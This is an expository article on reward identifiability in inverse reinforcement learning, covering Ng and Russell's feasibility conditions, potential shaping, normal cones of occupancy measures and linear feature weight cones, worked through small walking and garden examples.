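# Identifiability of rewards from optimal behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning

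## Background: optimal behaviour and the problem of inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how it acts. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number attached to each situation, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, an observer watches an expert and tries to infer the reward that the expert is maximising. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

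Different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For example, someone who walks home through a park may love trees or hate traffic. Identifiability concerns how much of the reward an observer could determine from perfect knowledge of the behaviour. More data of the same kind reduces sampling error but not this ambiguity.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the expert's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The environment is everything in this list except the reward.

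The walk home from work has four states: the junction outside the office, the park, the main road, and home. At the junction the walker chooses between two actions, park and road. In the other states the only action is to carry on. The road leads home in one step. The park paths wind, so carrying on there leads home with probability 3/4 and leaves the walker in the park with probability 1/4. Once home, the walker stays there. Let the reward be 0 at the junction, 0.2 for each step in the park, −0.5 on the road and 1 for each step at home, and let γ = 0.8, so a reward one step away counts for 0.8 of the same reward now.

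A policy π is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. Its value V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards. The action value Q(s,a) is the same sum for an agent who takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

We can compute the walk's values by working backwards from home. At home, V = 1 + 0.8V, so V(home) = 5. The road's value is −0.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 3.5. At the park, V = 0.2 + 0.8 × (3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × V), so V(park) = 4. At the junction, Q is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for the park and 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8 for the road.

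A policy is optimal when no single change of action, in any state, would improve on it. In symbols, Q(s,π(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) for every state s and action a, where Q belongs to π itself. This is the Bellman condition, and it amounts to requiring that V solve

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

The equation has exactly one solution V, but more than one policy may attain it when actions tie for best. For the walker, the park is the only optimal choice.

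The words "in any state" matter because a policy can earn the highest possible return from the start and still not be optimal, if it prescribes a bad action in a state it never reaches (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

### The inverse problem

In IRL, the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, sees how the expert behaves, and has to infer the reward R. The observer also needs an assumption linking behaviour to reward. Unless stated otherwise, we make the classical assumption that the expert's policy is optimal.

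Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour at that year's Conference on Computational Learning Theory. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first formal treatment, including an exact description of all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. According to Rawat and Rust, they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to supply a reward for building an agent that acts successfully. The paper's abstract identifies degeneracy, the existence of a large set of rewards that fit the behaviour, as a key issue in every version of the problem.

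Similar work in control theory and economics predates inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Control theorists date inverse optimal control to Kalman's 1964 work on linear-quadratic systems, and economists have estimated preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Both economists and IRL researchers have had to deal with the problem that different preferences can produce the same behaviour.

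### Linear features and feature counts

The observer has a lot to infer if each state's reward is a separate unknown number. A common simplification is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each state s has a feature vector φ(s), and R(s) = w·φ(s) for some unknown weight vector w. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example. One feature indicates whether the car has just collided with another, a second indicates whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights express how the driver trades these off. Abbeel and Ng note that the same approach works with features of state-action pairs.

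The gain is that a policy's return becomes linear in the weights. Starting from a random initial state and following π through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on,

return of π = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]

= E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ]

= w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π).

The first line is the definition of return, the second substitutes the linear reward, and the third moves w outside the expectation and the sum because w depends on neither chance nor time. The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature counts, which are the expected totals of each feature with later amounts discounted. It depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward.

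We can give the walk three features, each equal to 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere: greenery in the park, traffic on the road, and being home. The reward above then has weights w = (0.2, −0.5, 1). A walker who chooses the park is there at step one, and the probability of still being there is divided by four at each later step, so the greenery count is 0.8 + 0.8²/4 + 0.8³/16 + … = 1.

| Choice at the junction | Greenery | Traffic | Home | Return w·μ |
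|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Road | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The returns match the Q values found earlier. An observer who does not know w can still compute the three middle columns. If the walker chose the park, the observer also knows that the return in the first row must be at least as high as the return in the second.

### What the observer sees

"The expert's behaviour" can mean several things, and the conclusions an observer may draw depend on which.

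In the most informative case, the learner knows the expert's complete policy, meaning the expert's action in every state, including states the expert never enters. Most exact identifiability results assume this. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the policy observation setting and concede that the assumption is often too strong.

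More often the observer has only a few trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. A trajectory reveals the policy only in the states it visits. If the main road also had a bus stop, and so a second action, the observer would never learn whether a walker who always goes through the park would board the bus. Amin and Singh therefore count a reward as consistent with a trajectory if at least one way of filling in the missing actions gives an optimal policy for that reward. Removing states from the observations can enlarge the set of consistent rewards but never shrink it.

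A third kind of data is how often the expert takes each action in each state. Suppose the walker takes the park on six days out of ten. A strictly optimal walker would do this only if the two routes were exactly tied. If the walker is instead softly optimal, choosing better actions more often but not always choosing the best, the same record is evidence of a mild preference for the park. Under soft optimality, the frequencies therefore provide information about how much better one action is than another, which cannot be seen from a strictly optimal policy.

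### What it means to identify a reward

The reward is point identified if only one reward is consistent with the data. It is partially identified if the data exclude some rewards but leave more than one, and the natural answer is then the whole remaining set. Identification up to an equivalence class is an intermediate case, in which many rewards remain but differ only by transformations from a stated list, such as multiplication by a positive number.

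A strictly optimal policy cannot point-identify the reward. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are finitely many policies that pick one action per state, |A|^|S| in total, but rewards vary continuously, so at least one policy must be optimal for infinitely many rewards. In the walk, there are two such policies and three weights to find, so seeing which way the walker turns gives one bit of information about three real numbers. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem as "inherently ill-posed" for this reason.

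Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) made the idea of an equivalence class precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward R into data f(R), and group together all rewards that produce the same data. Whether the ambiguity within a group matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. It is harmless for computing another object g(R), such as an optimal policy in a new environment, exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

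Each reward yields one f(R), so the groups in this framework never overlap. The feasible reward set of an observed policy is the set of rewards under which that policy is optimal. Unlike the groups, the feasible sets of different policies can overlap. For example, the zero reward makes both the park and the road optimal, so it belongs to the feasible sets of both choices. If f(R) is the full list of optimal policies, the zero reward and the walker's true reward fall into different groups, but an observer who sees only one optimal policy from that list cannot tell them apart.

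### Recovering the reward and recovering the behaviour

Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two aims of IRL. One is to learn the reward for its own sake, as when eliciting someone's preferences. The other is apprenticeship learning, where the reward is a means to a good policy. Apprenticeship learning demands much less. Abbeel and Ng show that it is enough to find a policy π whose feature counts μ(π) lie within a distance ε of the expert's. The two returns differ by w·(μ(π) − μ(expert)), where w is the reward's weight vector, so they differ by at most ε if w has length at most 1. This bound holds for every such w, so nobody has to know the right one. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward.

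They also show that, with k features, 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ) trajectories suffice to come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ. For three features, γ = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 72,000 walks home. This worst-case bound is finite, whereas no number of walks would be enough to identify w.

The difference between the two aims matters when the environment changes. Suppose the park closes and the walker must choose between a main road with greenery and traffic and a back alley with neither, each one step from home. A walker with weights (1, 0, 0), who cares only about greenery, takes the main road, while one with weights (0, −1, 0), who minds only traffic, takes the alley. Both would have walked through the park before it closed. A copy of the old policy doesn't specify which route to take now, and mistaking one walker's reward for the other's leads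 to the wrong choice.

A reward is worth inferring because it can in principle carry over to new environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics of its training environment. How well the reward carries over depends on the ambiguity in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate find that, for the standard models of behaviour, this ambiguity is harmless if the learnt reward is used only in its original environment, but that robust transfer to a new one cannot be guaranteed.

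### Three sources of ambiguity

Amin and Singh trace the ambiguity to three causes. First, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything the expert does. Second, rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount to every state, leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Third, the observed behaviour may be too coarse to distinguish two rewards that would lead to different choices elsewhere.

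They call the ambiguity from constant rewards and rescaling representational, and regard it as largely superficial. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if both have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. For rewards attached to states, this happens exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) on four states are equivalent, because subtracting 1 from each value in the first and dividing by 3 gives the second.

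A convention can fix the units of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all state-action pairs. This excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant reward, which gives every policy the same return. Amin and Singh exclude constant rewards in their definition of success, which requires an algorithm to find a reward equivalent to the true one only when the true one is not constant. Any behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, so an observer could not recognise one from what the expert does.

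Coarse behaviour causes what they call experimental ambiguity, the more serious kind. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x and stops there. Only x may be rewarding, or another square y may also carry a smaller reward, with the agent passing through y whenever that adds no steps. Both rewards fit the same policy, and neither is a rescaling of the other. The rewards of the greenery lover and the traffic hater differ in the same way.

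Some rewards look degenerate only because the environment offers too few choices. With weights of (1, 1, 1), the walker gets a return of 4 by either route, so every policy is optimal even though the reward is not constant, since the junction earns 0. If the walker could stay at the junction, not every policy would be optimal.

The division is less clear when rewards may depend on the next state as well as the current one. Potential shaping adds to the reward the discount factor γ times a function's value at the next state, minus its value at the current state. Skalse and colleagues list it among the transformations that preserve optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities. For such rewards and a fixed γ, even an observer who could try every possible set of transition probabilities would remain uncertain about more than the reward's units.

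## The set of all rewards that make a policy optimal

An observer who knows the environment and the expert's whole policy can test any proposed reward against the Bellman condition. Each comparison between the expert's action and an alternative gives a linear inequality in the unknown reward, so the feasible reward set is the solution set of a finite list of these inequalities. Ng and Russell derived the list for rewards that depend only on the state in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. When the reward may also depend on the action, a simpler description generates every feasible reward directly.

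### Ng and Russell's theorem

Write R as a vector with one entry per state. Let P_a be the matrix whose row s holds the probabilities of each next state after action a in state s, and let P_π be the same matrix for the expert's own actions. The theorem is that π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality must hold in every entry. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article, states it for an expert who takes the same action a₁ everywhere. This loses no generality, because we can relabel the actions in each state.

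The proof, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begins the same way for a robotics class, starts from the Bellman condition Q(s,π(s)) ≥ Q(s,a). Both sides contain R(s), since the reward doesn't depend on the action. Cancelling it and dividing by γ leaves a comparison of expected next-state values:

P_πV ≥ P_aV for every action a.

We now write V in terms of R. The expert's value satisfies V = R + γP_πV, or (I − γP_π)V = R. The matrix I − γP_π is invertible. If it were not, some non-zero vector x would satisfy x = γP_πx. Each entry of P_πx is an average of the entries of x, so the largest entry of x in absolute value would be at most γ times itself, which is impossible because γ < 1. Hence V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, and substituting this gives the theorem. Every step also works in reverse, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

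The inverse in the theorem expands as I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an expert who starts in s. The theorem has one row for each state s and each rejected action a. The row's entries are the differences in expected discounted visits to each state, from the next step onwards, between following the policy in s and trying a once before returning to the policy. The sum of these differences, weighted by each state's reward, must be at least zero.

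In the walk home, only the junction offers a choice. A walker who has just entered the park makes 1.25 discounted visits to the park and 3.75 to home. From the road the counts are 1 for the road and 4 for home. The single row is therefore

1.25 R(park) − R(road) − 0.25 R(home) ≥ 0.

With rewards of 0.2, −0.5 and 1, the left side is 0.5. Discounting this by one step gives 0.4, the difference between the Q values of 3.2 and 2.8. An observer who sees the walker choose the park learns only that the reward satisfies this inequality.

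The coefficients in a row always sum to zero, because any course of action makes 1/(1−γ) discounted visits in total. This is why adding the same amount to every state's reward changes nothing. Sums and positive multiples of feasible rewards are also feasible, which makes the feasible set a convex cone. (When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the rows become half-space constraints on the weights.)

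The cone is unbounded (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*), so researchers often restrict it before computing with it. For example, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep only rewards whose values lie between −1 and 1.

### A two-state example

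Suppose a garden has one bench in the shade and one in the sun. At each step a visitor either stays put or changes benches, and γ = 0.8. The expert moves from the shade to the sun and then stays there. With the states in the order shade, sun, both rows of P_π are (0, 1), and both rows of the matrix for the rejected actions are (1, 0). The inverse is

(I − 0.8P_π)⁻¹ = [1 4; 0 5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying (−1, 1) by this matrix gives (−1, 1) again, so both states yield the same inequality, R(sun) ≥ R(shade). The feasible set is half of the plane of possible rewards.

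Now suppose the expert always stays on their current bench. Here P_π = I and the inverse is 5I. The row for the shade requires R(shade) ≥ R(sun), and the row for the sun requires the opposite, so only constant rewards make this policy optimal. The obvious explanation is that the expert dislikes moving, which a reward that depends only on the state can't express.

### Rewards on states and actions

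Let the reward be r(s,a), so that Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′). Write PV for the expected next-state value, which depends on both s and a. A reward is feasible exactly when we can write it as

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ(PV)(s,a) + A(s,a),

where V is any function of the state, and A is zero on the expert's actions and at most zero on all others.

Every feasible reward can be written in this form by taking V to be the expert's value function and A to be the advantage Q − V, which measures how much better an action is than following the policy. If the expert is optimal, no advantage is positive, and the advantage of any action the expert takes is zero. Conversely, suppose r is built from any V and any A that meets these two conditions. Since A is zero on the expert's actions, V = r + γPV there. The only solution to this equation is the expert's true value function, so Q − V = A. Since A is never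 positive, the expert is optimal.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls descriptions like Ng and Russell's "implicit" and descriptions like this one "explicit". Metelli and colleagues use the explicit form for tasks that last a fixed number of steps, with a separate V and A for each step and V equal to zero after the last step.

The term V − γPV is the freedom of potential shaping. Shaping with a function Φ adds γPΦ − Φ to the reward, which is V − γPV if Φ = −V. To see why this never changes the best policy, add up what it contributes along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

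[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

All the shaping terms along a path cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping lowers V(s) and Q(s,a) by Φ(s) and leaves the advantages unchanged. They credit the transformation to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case Φ = −c/(1−γ), although this equivalence can fail in tasks that end.

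We can think of −A as a penalty on each action the expert avoids. The observer knows that these penalties are nonnegative but not how large they are, and each can vary independently of the others. Rescaling the reward multiplies V and all the penalties by the same number, so it accounts for only a small part of this freedom.

In the garden, the reward consists of four numbers. Writing f₁ for the fine on staying in the shade and f₂ for the fine on returning to it, we get

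r(move to sun) = V(shade) − 0.8 V(sun)

r(stay in shade) = 0.2 V(shade) − f₁

r(stay in sun) = 0.2 V(sun)

r(return to shade) = V(sun) − 0.8 V(shade) − f₂.

Any V and any non-negative fines give a reward under which the expert is optimal. Here are four of them.

| V(shade), V(sun) | f₁, f₂ | Move to sun | Stay in shade | Stay in sun | Return to shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
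| 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 10, 5 | 0.8, 0.8 | 6 | 1.2 | 1 | −3.8 |
| 4, 5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

In the top row, which is the natural reading, the visitor gets 1 for each step that starts in the sun. In the next row, the visitor has no taste for sun and only dislikes two particular actions. In the row with V(shade) = 10, starting in the shade is worth more than starting in the sun because the visitor enjoys the move. These three rewards have the same advantages and differ only by shaping. The bottom row has no fines, so every policy is optimal, even though its largest immediate reward is for leaving the sun.

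### How wide the set is

With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward on state-action pairs has |S||A| entries. For a deterministic expert, the value function V has |S| free entries and the nonnegative penalties A have |S|(|A|−1), one for each rejected action, which makes |S||A| in total. Different choices of V and A always give different rewards, because the rewards on the expert's actions determine V and the remaining rewards then determine A. The feasible set therefore has the same dimension as the space of all rewards. A deterministic expert rules out many rewards but imposes no equation relating the reward's entries.

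An expert who is seen taking two different actions in the same state provides more information. Both must have an advantage of zero, which removes one fine and with it one dimension. If the garden visitor sometimes stays in the shade, then f₁ = 0, and eliminating V from the formulas above gives

r(move to sun) + 4 r(stay in sun) = 5 r(stay in shade).

This is an equality among three of the four unknown numbers. The equality is the same whether the visitor stays in the shade nine times in ten or once in a thousand. Metelli and colleagues make the general point that, under strict optimality, it matters whether the expert ever takes an action, but not how often.

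This makes the feasible set much more sensitive to some errors than to others. Metelli and colleagues measure the distance between two feasible sets by how far a reward in either one can be from the nearest reward in the other. They show that this distance is at most 2ρ/(1+ρ), where ρ combines errors in the transition probabilities with errors about which actions the expert takes, weighted by the number of steps left. If the total error in the transition probabilities is 0.01 with ten steps left, and the actions are correct, then ρ = 0.1 and the bound is about 0.18. But mistaking an action the expert never takes for one they do take, or the reverse, makes both ρ and the bound at least 1. For comparison, two rewards between −1 and 1 can be at most 2 apart. A single slip by a human expert would have this effect if it were read as a deliberate choice.

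The number of dimensions also depends on whether the reward can vary with the action. If rewards depend only on the state, the fines are no longer independent. Both must equal 0.8 × (R(sun) − R(shade)) for the visitor who seeks the sun, and both must be zero for the visitor who stays put. Metelli and colleagues show that restricting rewards to states also breaks their guarantee about small errors. Suppose one action leads to state s₊ with probability just over one half and otherwise to s₋, while another leads to each state with probability exactly one half. If the expert prefers the first action, s₊ must have the higher reward. But if the observer estimates the first action's probability of reaching s₊ as just under one half, the same choice implies that s₋ has the higher reward. The true and estimated feasible sets are then at least 1 apart, however small the error in the probability.

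Letting rewards depend on actions makes the feasible set more stable, but it also allows explanations such as a visitor who doesn't care about sun and dislikes two particular actions. Whether to allow such explanations is a judgement about the expert that we can't make from the observed policy.

### The same set as a normal cone

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* describes the set geometrically. A policy's occupancy measure d(s,a) is the discounted frequency with which it takes action a in state s, multiplied by 1−γ so that the frequencies sum to one. The policy's return, multiplied by 1−γ, is then r·d. A non-negative vector d is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies a flow equation for every state s,

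Σ d(s,a) = (1−γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, the left sum is over actions and the right sum is over all state-action pairs. The equation balances how often the agent is in a state against how often it starts or arrives there. The solutions form a polytope, which is a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. We can call it Φ, since potential functions don't come up in this part.

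Let d_E be the expert's occupancy measure. The expert earns the highest possible return exactly when

r·(d_E − d) ≥ 0 for every d in Φ.

The rewards that satisfy this condition form the normal cone to the polytope Φ at the expert's point d_E, which is the set of directions in which no point of Φ lies further out than d_E.

For a garden visitor who starts in the shade, the polytope is a triangle in four-dimensional space. Its corners are below.

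| Policy | Move to sun | Stay in shade | Stay in sun | Return to shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the sun and stay | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Stay in the shade | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go back and forth | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

Comparing the expert's corner with the other two, and clearing fractions, gives

r(move to sun) + 4 r(stay in sun) ≥ 5 r(stay in shade)

1.8 r(stay in sun) ≥ 0.8 r(move to sun) + r(return to shade).

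These are the conditions f₁ ≥ 0 and f₂ ≥ 0 again. If the expert sometimes stays in the shade, its policy lies on the edge between two corners. Both corners must have the same return, which gives the equality found earlier. A shaping reward V − γPV is perpendicular to the triangle, so adding it changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

The paper normalises rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. This discards only their scale and zero point, which don't affect which policies are optimal because every occupancy measure also sums to one. For example, the natural reward (0, 0, 1, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5).

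The normal cone involves infinitely many inequalities, one for each point of Φ, but linear programming reduces them to a finite list. A linear programme maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, and each has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. Maximising r·d over Φ is the dual of minimising (1−γ)p₀·v over functions v of the state that satisfy

v(s) − γ(Pv)(s,a) ≥ r(s,a) for every s and a.

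The expert is therefore optimal exactly when some v satisfies these constraints and also (1−γ)p₀·v = r·d_E. We can recover V and A from this. By the flow equations, the gap between the two sides of the last equality is

(1−γ)p₀·v − r·d_E = Σ d_E(s,a) [v(s) − γ(Pv)(s,a) − r(s,a)].

The bracketed term is the negated advantage, −A, which is never negative. The gap is therefore zero only if this term is zero for every state-action pair the expert visits.

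In practice, a standard solver can search the set by treating both r and v as unknowns. The paper also allows for an expert whose return is up to ε below optimal by letting the gap be as large as ε.

The one difference from Ng and Russell's condition is that the normal cone concerns only the return from the start, so it does not depend on what the expert would do in states they never enter. Suppose the visitor starts in the sun and stays there. A reward of −10 for moving to the sun, 0 for staying in the shade and 1 for either action in the sun fits this behaviour. Under that reward, a visitor in the shade would never leave it, so the full policy of always seeking the sun is not optimal.

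Lazzati and Metelli likewise define the feasible set so that only the states the expert reaches impose constraints. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes that earlier papers used a narrower definition, which assumes the expert's policy is known in every state. If the observer has only recordings of behaviour, the wider set is the right one, because the narrower one depends on choices the observer has not seen.

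### Degenerate rewards and the strict definition

A reward is degenerate if every policy is optimal under it. In the explicit form, this happens exactly when A is zero everywhere, so the degenerate rewards are all those of the form V − γPV. They include the constant rewards and less obvious ones, such as the reward in the bottom row of the garden's reward table.

If the expert is deterministic and has real choices, a feasible reward picked at random would almost never be degenerate, because degenerate rewards have only |S| dimensions out of |S||A|. But solvers don't pick at random, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* warns that a linear programme with only the feasibility constraints may return a constant reward, depending on the objective and on how the solver breaks ties.

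A stricter definition of optimality removes them. It requires the best actions under the reward to be exactly the actions the expert takes, so every rejected action must be strictly worse. In the explicit form, each fine must be greater than zero. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the consequence for a reward that passes this test: the expert's policy is the only optimal one. In geometric terms, the strict rule keeps the interior of the cone and discards its boundary. (If the expert mixes actions, the cone has fewer dimensions, and the interior is taken within those.)

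The strict rule excludes a fine of zero but allows a fine of one millionth, so practically degenerate rewards survive and the set has as many dimensions as before. The rule also assumes that the expert takes every optimal action at least sometimes. A visitor who is indifferent between the benches, but always goes to the sunny one out of habit, has a constant reward, which the strict rule would exclude. The ordinary definition never excludes the true reward as long as the expert is optimal. It is therefore safer for an observer who has watched a single deterministic expert, though choosing among the remaining rewards needs some other justification.

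### Which changes to a reward leave the optimal policies alone

Skalse and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction. They start from one reward, R₁, and describe every other reward, R₂, that has exactly the same optimal actions in every state of the same environment. Their rewards may depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. They call R₂ an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is some function Ψ of the state such that

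E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. The expectation is over the next state s′.

They prove that these transformations, and no others, preserve the set of optimal policies. Since every state has at least one optimal action, Ψ(s) equals the largest value of the left side over all actions. This is the Bellman equation for R₂, and its only solution is the optimal value function of R₂, so Ψ must be that function. The actions that reach equality are therefore the optimal actions for R₂, and by assumption they are also the optimal actions for R₁. Conversely, if two rewards share their optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ serves as Ψ. Ψ therefore corresponds to V, and the shortfall in the inequality is the penalty for a suboptimal action. This extends the strict definition to rewards that can also depend on the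 next state.

Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are special cases. Another is S′-redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average reward the same. In the walk home, each step in the park leaves the walker there with probability 1/4, so a reward of 0.2 for the step has the same effect as a reward of 0.8 if the walker is still in the park afterwards and nothing otherwise. Redistribution can also assign any reward to transitions that never happen. This doesn't change which policies are optimal in the original environment, but it may in a new one where those transitions are possible.

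Changing the rewards can change the optimal policy even if their order stays the same. In the walk home, suppose we change the park's reward from 0.2 to 0.05 and the road's from −0.5 to −0.05. Home still has the highest reward, followed by the park, the junction at zero, and the road. But the junction's Q values become 3.05 for the park and 3.16 for the road, so the walker should now take the road.

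Skalse and colleagues also prove how much of the reward can be identified from more detailed information than the set of optimal actions. The Q function determines the reward up to redistribution, and determines it completely if the reward depends only on the state and action. The advantages determine the reward up to redistribution and shaping, so they give how much worse each action is than the best one, but not V. The set of optimal actions determines only which advantages are zero, whereas all the advantages can be recovered from how often a softly optimal expert chooses each action.

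The remaining ambiguity does not matter for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. But Skalse and colleagues caution that practical learning algorithms may fail to find the best policy, so the ranking of the others can matter too. Optimality-preserving transformations can change that ranking. In the garden, with both fines at 0.8, a visitor who starts in the shade and never leaves loses 4 compared with the expert, while one who goes back and forth loses about 1.8. If we cut the fine on staying in the shade to 0.1, the expert's behaviour is still optimal, but the loss from never leaving falls to 0.5 and the ranking of the two inferior policies reverses.

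## Linear features and the cone of consistent weights

When every state-action pair can have its own reward, a garden visitor who seeks the sun may not like sun at all, but only dislike two particular actions. Linear features can exclude such explanations. The observer decides in advance which properties φ of a situation could matter to the expert, and the reward must then be a weighted sum w·φ of those properties. For such problems, *Reward Compatibility* restricts the feasible set to rewards that are linear in the features, so we can describe each reward in it with one weight per feature.

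The slice is the weight cone, which Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the behavioural equivalence class of the policy. They also point out that linearity is not very restrictive, because a feature can be any function of the state. The assumption that the observer has chosen the right features is more restrictive.

### Deriving the inequalities

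Let μ(s,a) be the feature counts of an agent who takes action a in state s and follows the expert's policy π from then on. Since the reward is linear in the features, Q(s,a) = w·μ(s,a). The Bellman condition Q(s,π(s)) ≥ Q(s,b) therefore becomes

w·(μ(s,π(s)) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0 for every state s and every alternative action b.

The vector in brackets gives how much more of each feature the agent collects by following the policy in s than by taking b once and then returning to the policy. If the expert takes several actions in the same state, the inequality must hold for each of them.

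We can try this on the visitor who moves to the sunny bench and stays there, with γ = 0.8 and two features. "Sun" equals 1 on each step that starts in the sun, and "moving" equals 1 on each step in which the visitor changes benches.

| Bench | Choice | Sun | Moving | Expert's counts minus these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | Move (expert) | 4 | 1 | |
| Shade | Stay | 3.2 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Sun | Stay (expert) | 5 | 0 | |
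| Sun | Move | 4.2 | 1.8 | (0.8, −1.8) |

Multiplying both difference vectors by 5 gives

4w(sun) + w(moving) ≥ 0

4w(sun) − 9w(moving) ≥ 0.

If the sun has a weight of 1, moving can have any weight from −4 to 4/9, so the visitor may hate moving or mildly enjoy it. But every non-zero solution gives the sun a positive weight, so the observer knows that the visitor likes the sun. The same behaviour did not support that conclusion without features.

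Each inequality holds on one side of a plane through the origin, so the weights that satisfy all of them form a convex cone, as feasible rewards do in general. Only the direction of the weights matters, so n weights have n − 1 degrees of freedom, as Shi and Knox (2026) note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. They apply the same geometry to human preferences. Each time a person says which of two trajectories is better, the answer cuts the cone with another plane through the origin.

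### Why single deviations are enough

The inequalities compare the expert only with an agent who departs from the policy once. On a 9×9 grid with four actions per cell, this gives 243 inequalities, although there are 4⁸¹ (about 6 × 10⁴⁸) deterministic policies.

The short list suffices because we can undo departures one at a time, starting with the last. Take a plan that departs from π at some of the first n steps and follows it afterwards. The last departure is a single deviation, since the agent follows π from then on, so undoing it can't lower the return. Repeating this for each earlier departure leaves π, so the original plan was no better than π. If a plan never stops departing, switching to π after the first n steps changes its return by at most a constant times γⁿ. The switched plan is no better than π, and the change goes to zero as n grows, so the original plan can't beat π either.

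The argument needs the inequalities to hold in every state, because a departure may lead anywhere.

### Computing the cone

We first need the feature counts from each state under the expert's policy. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows hold the features of the expert's action in each state, and let M be the matrix of counts. Then M = Φ + γP_πM, which is the linear system

(I − γP_π)M = Φ.

A single solve gives every column of M, one per feature. In the garden, the row for the sun is (1, 0)/(1 − 0.8) = (5, 0), and the row for the shade is (0, 1) + 0.8 × (5, 0) = (4, 1).

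The counts for an alternative action then take one more step:

μ(s,b) = φ(s,b) + γ Σ P(s′|s,b) M(s′), summing over next states s′.

Subtracting these from the expert's counts gives the difference vectors. These vectors do not depend on w, because the agent always returns to the expert's policy, which the observer already knows. The inequalities are therefore linear in w. If the features depend only on the state, substituting R = Φw into Ng and Russell's theorem gives the same inequalities, up to a factor of γ.

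Many of the inequalities are usually redundant. Suppose the garden also has a path round the pond, which brings the visitor back to the same bench in one step and counts as moving. The expert never takes it. This adds the difference vectors (0.8, −0.8) in the shade and (0, −1) in the sun. Of the four vectors we now have, two are combinations of the others:

(0.8, −1.8) = (0.8, 0.2) + 2 × (0, −1)

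(0.8, −0.8) = (0.8, 0.2) + (0, −1).

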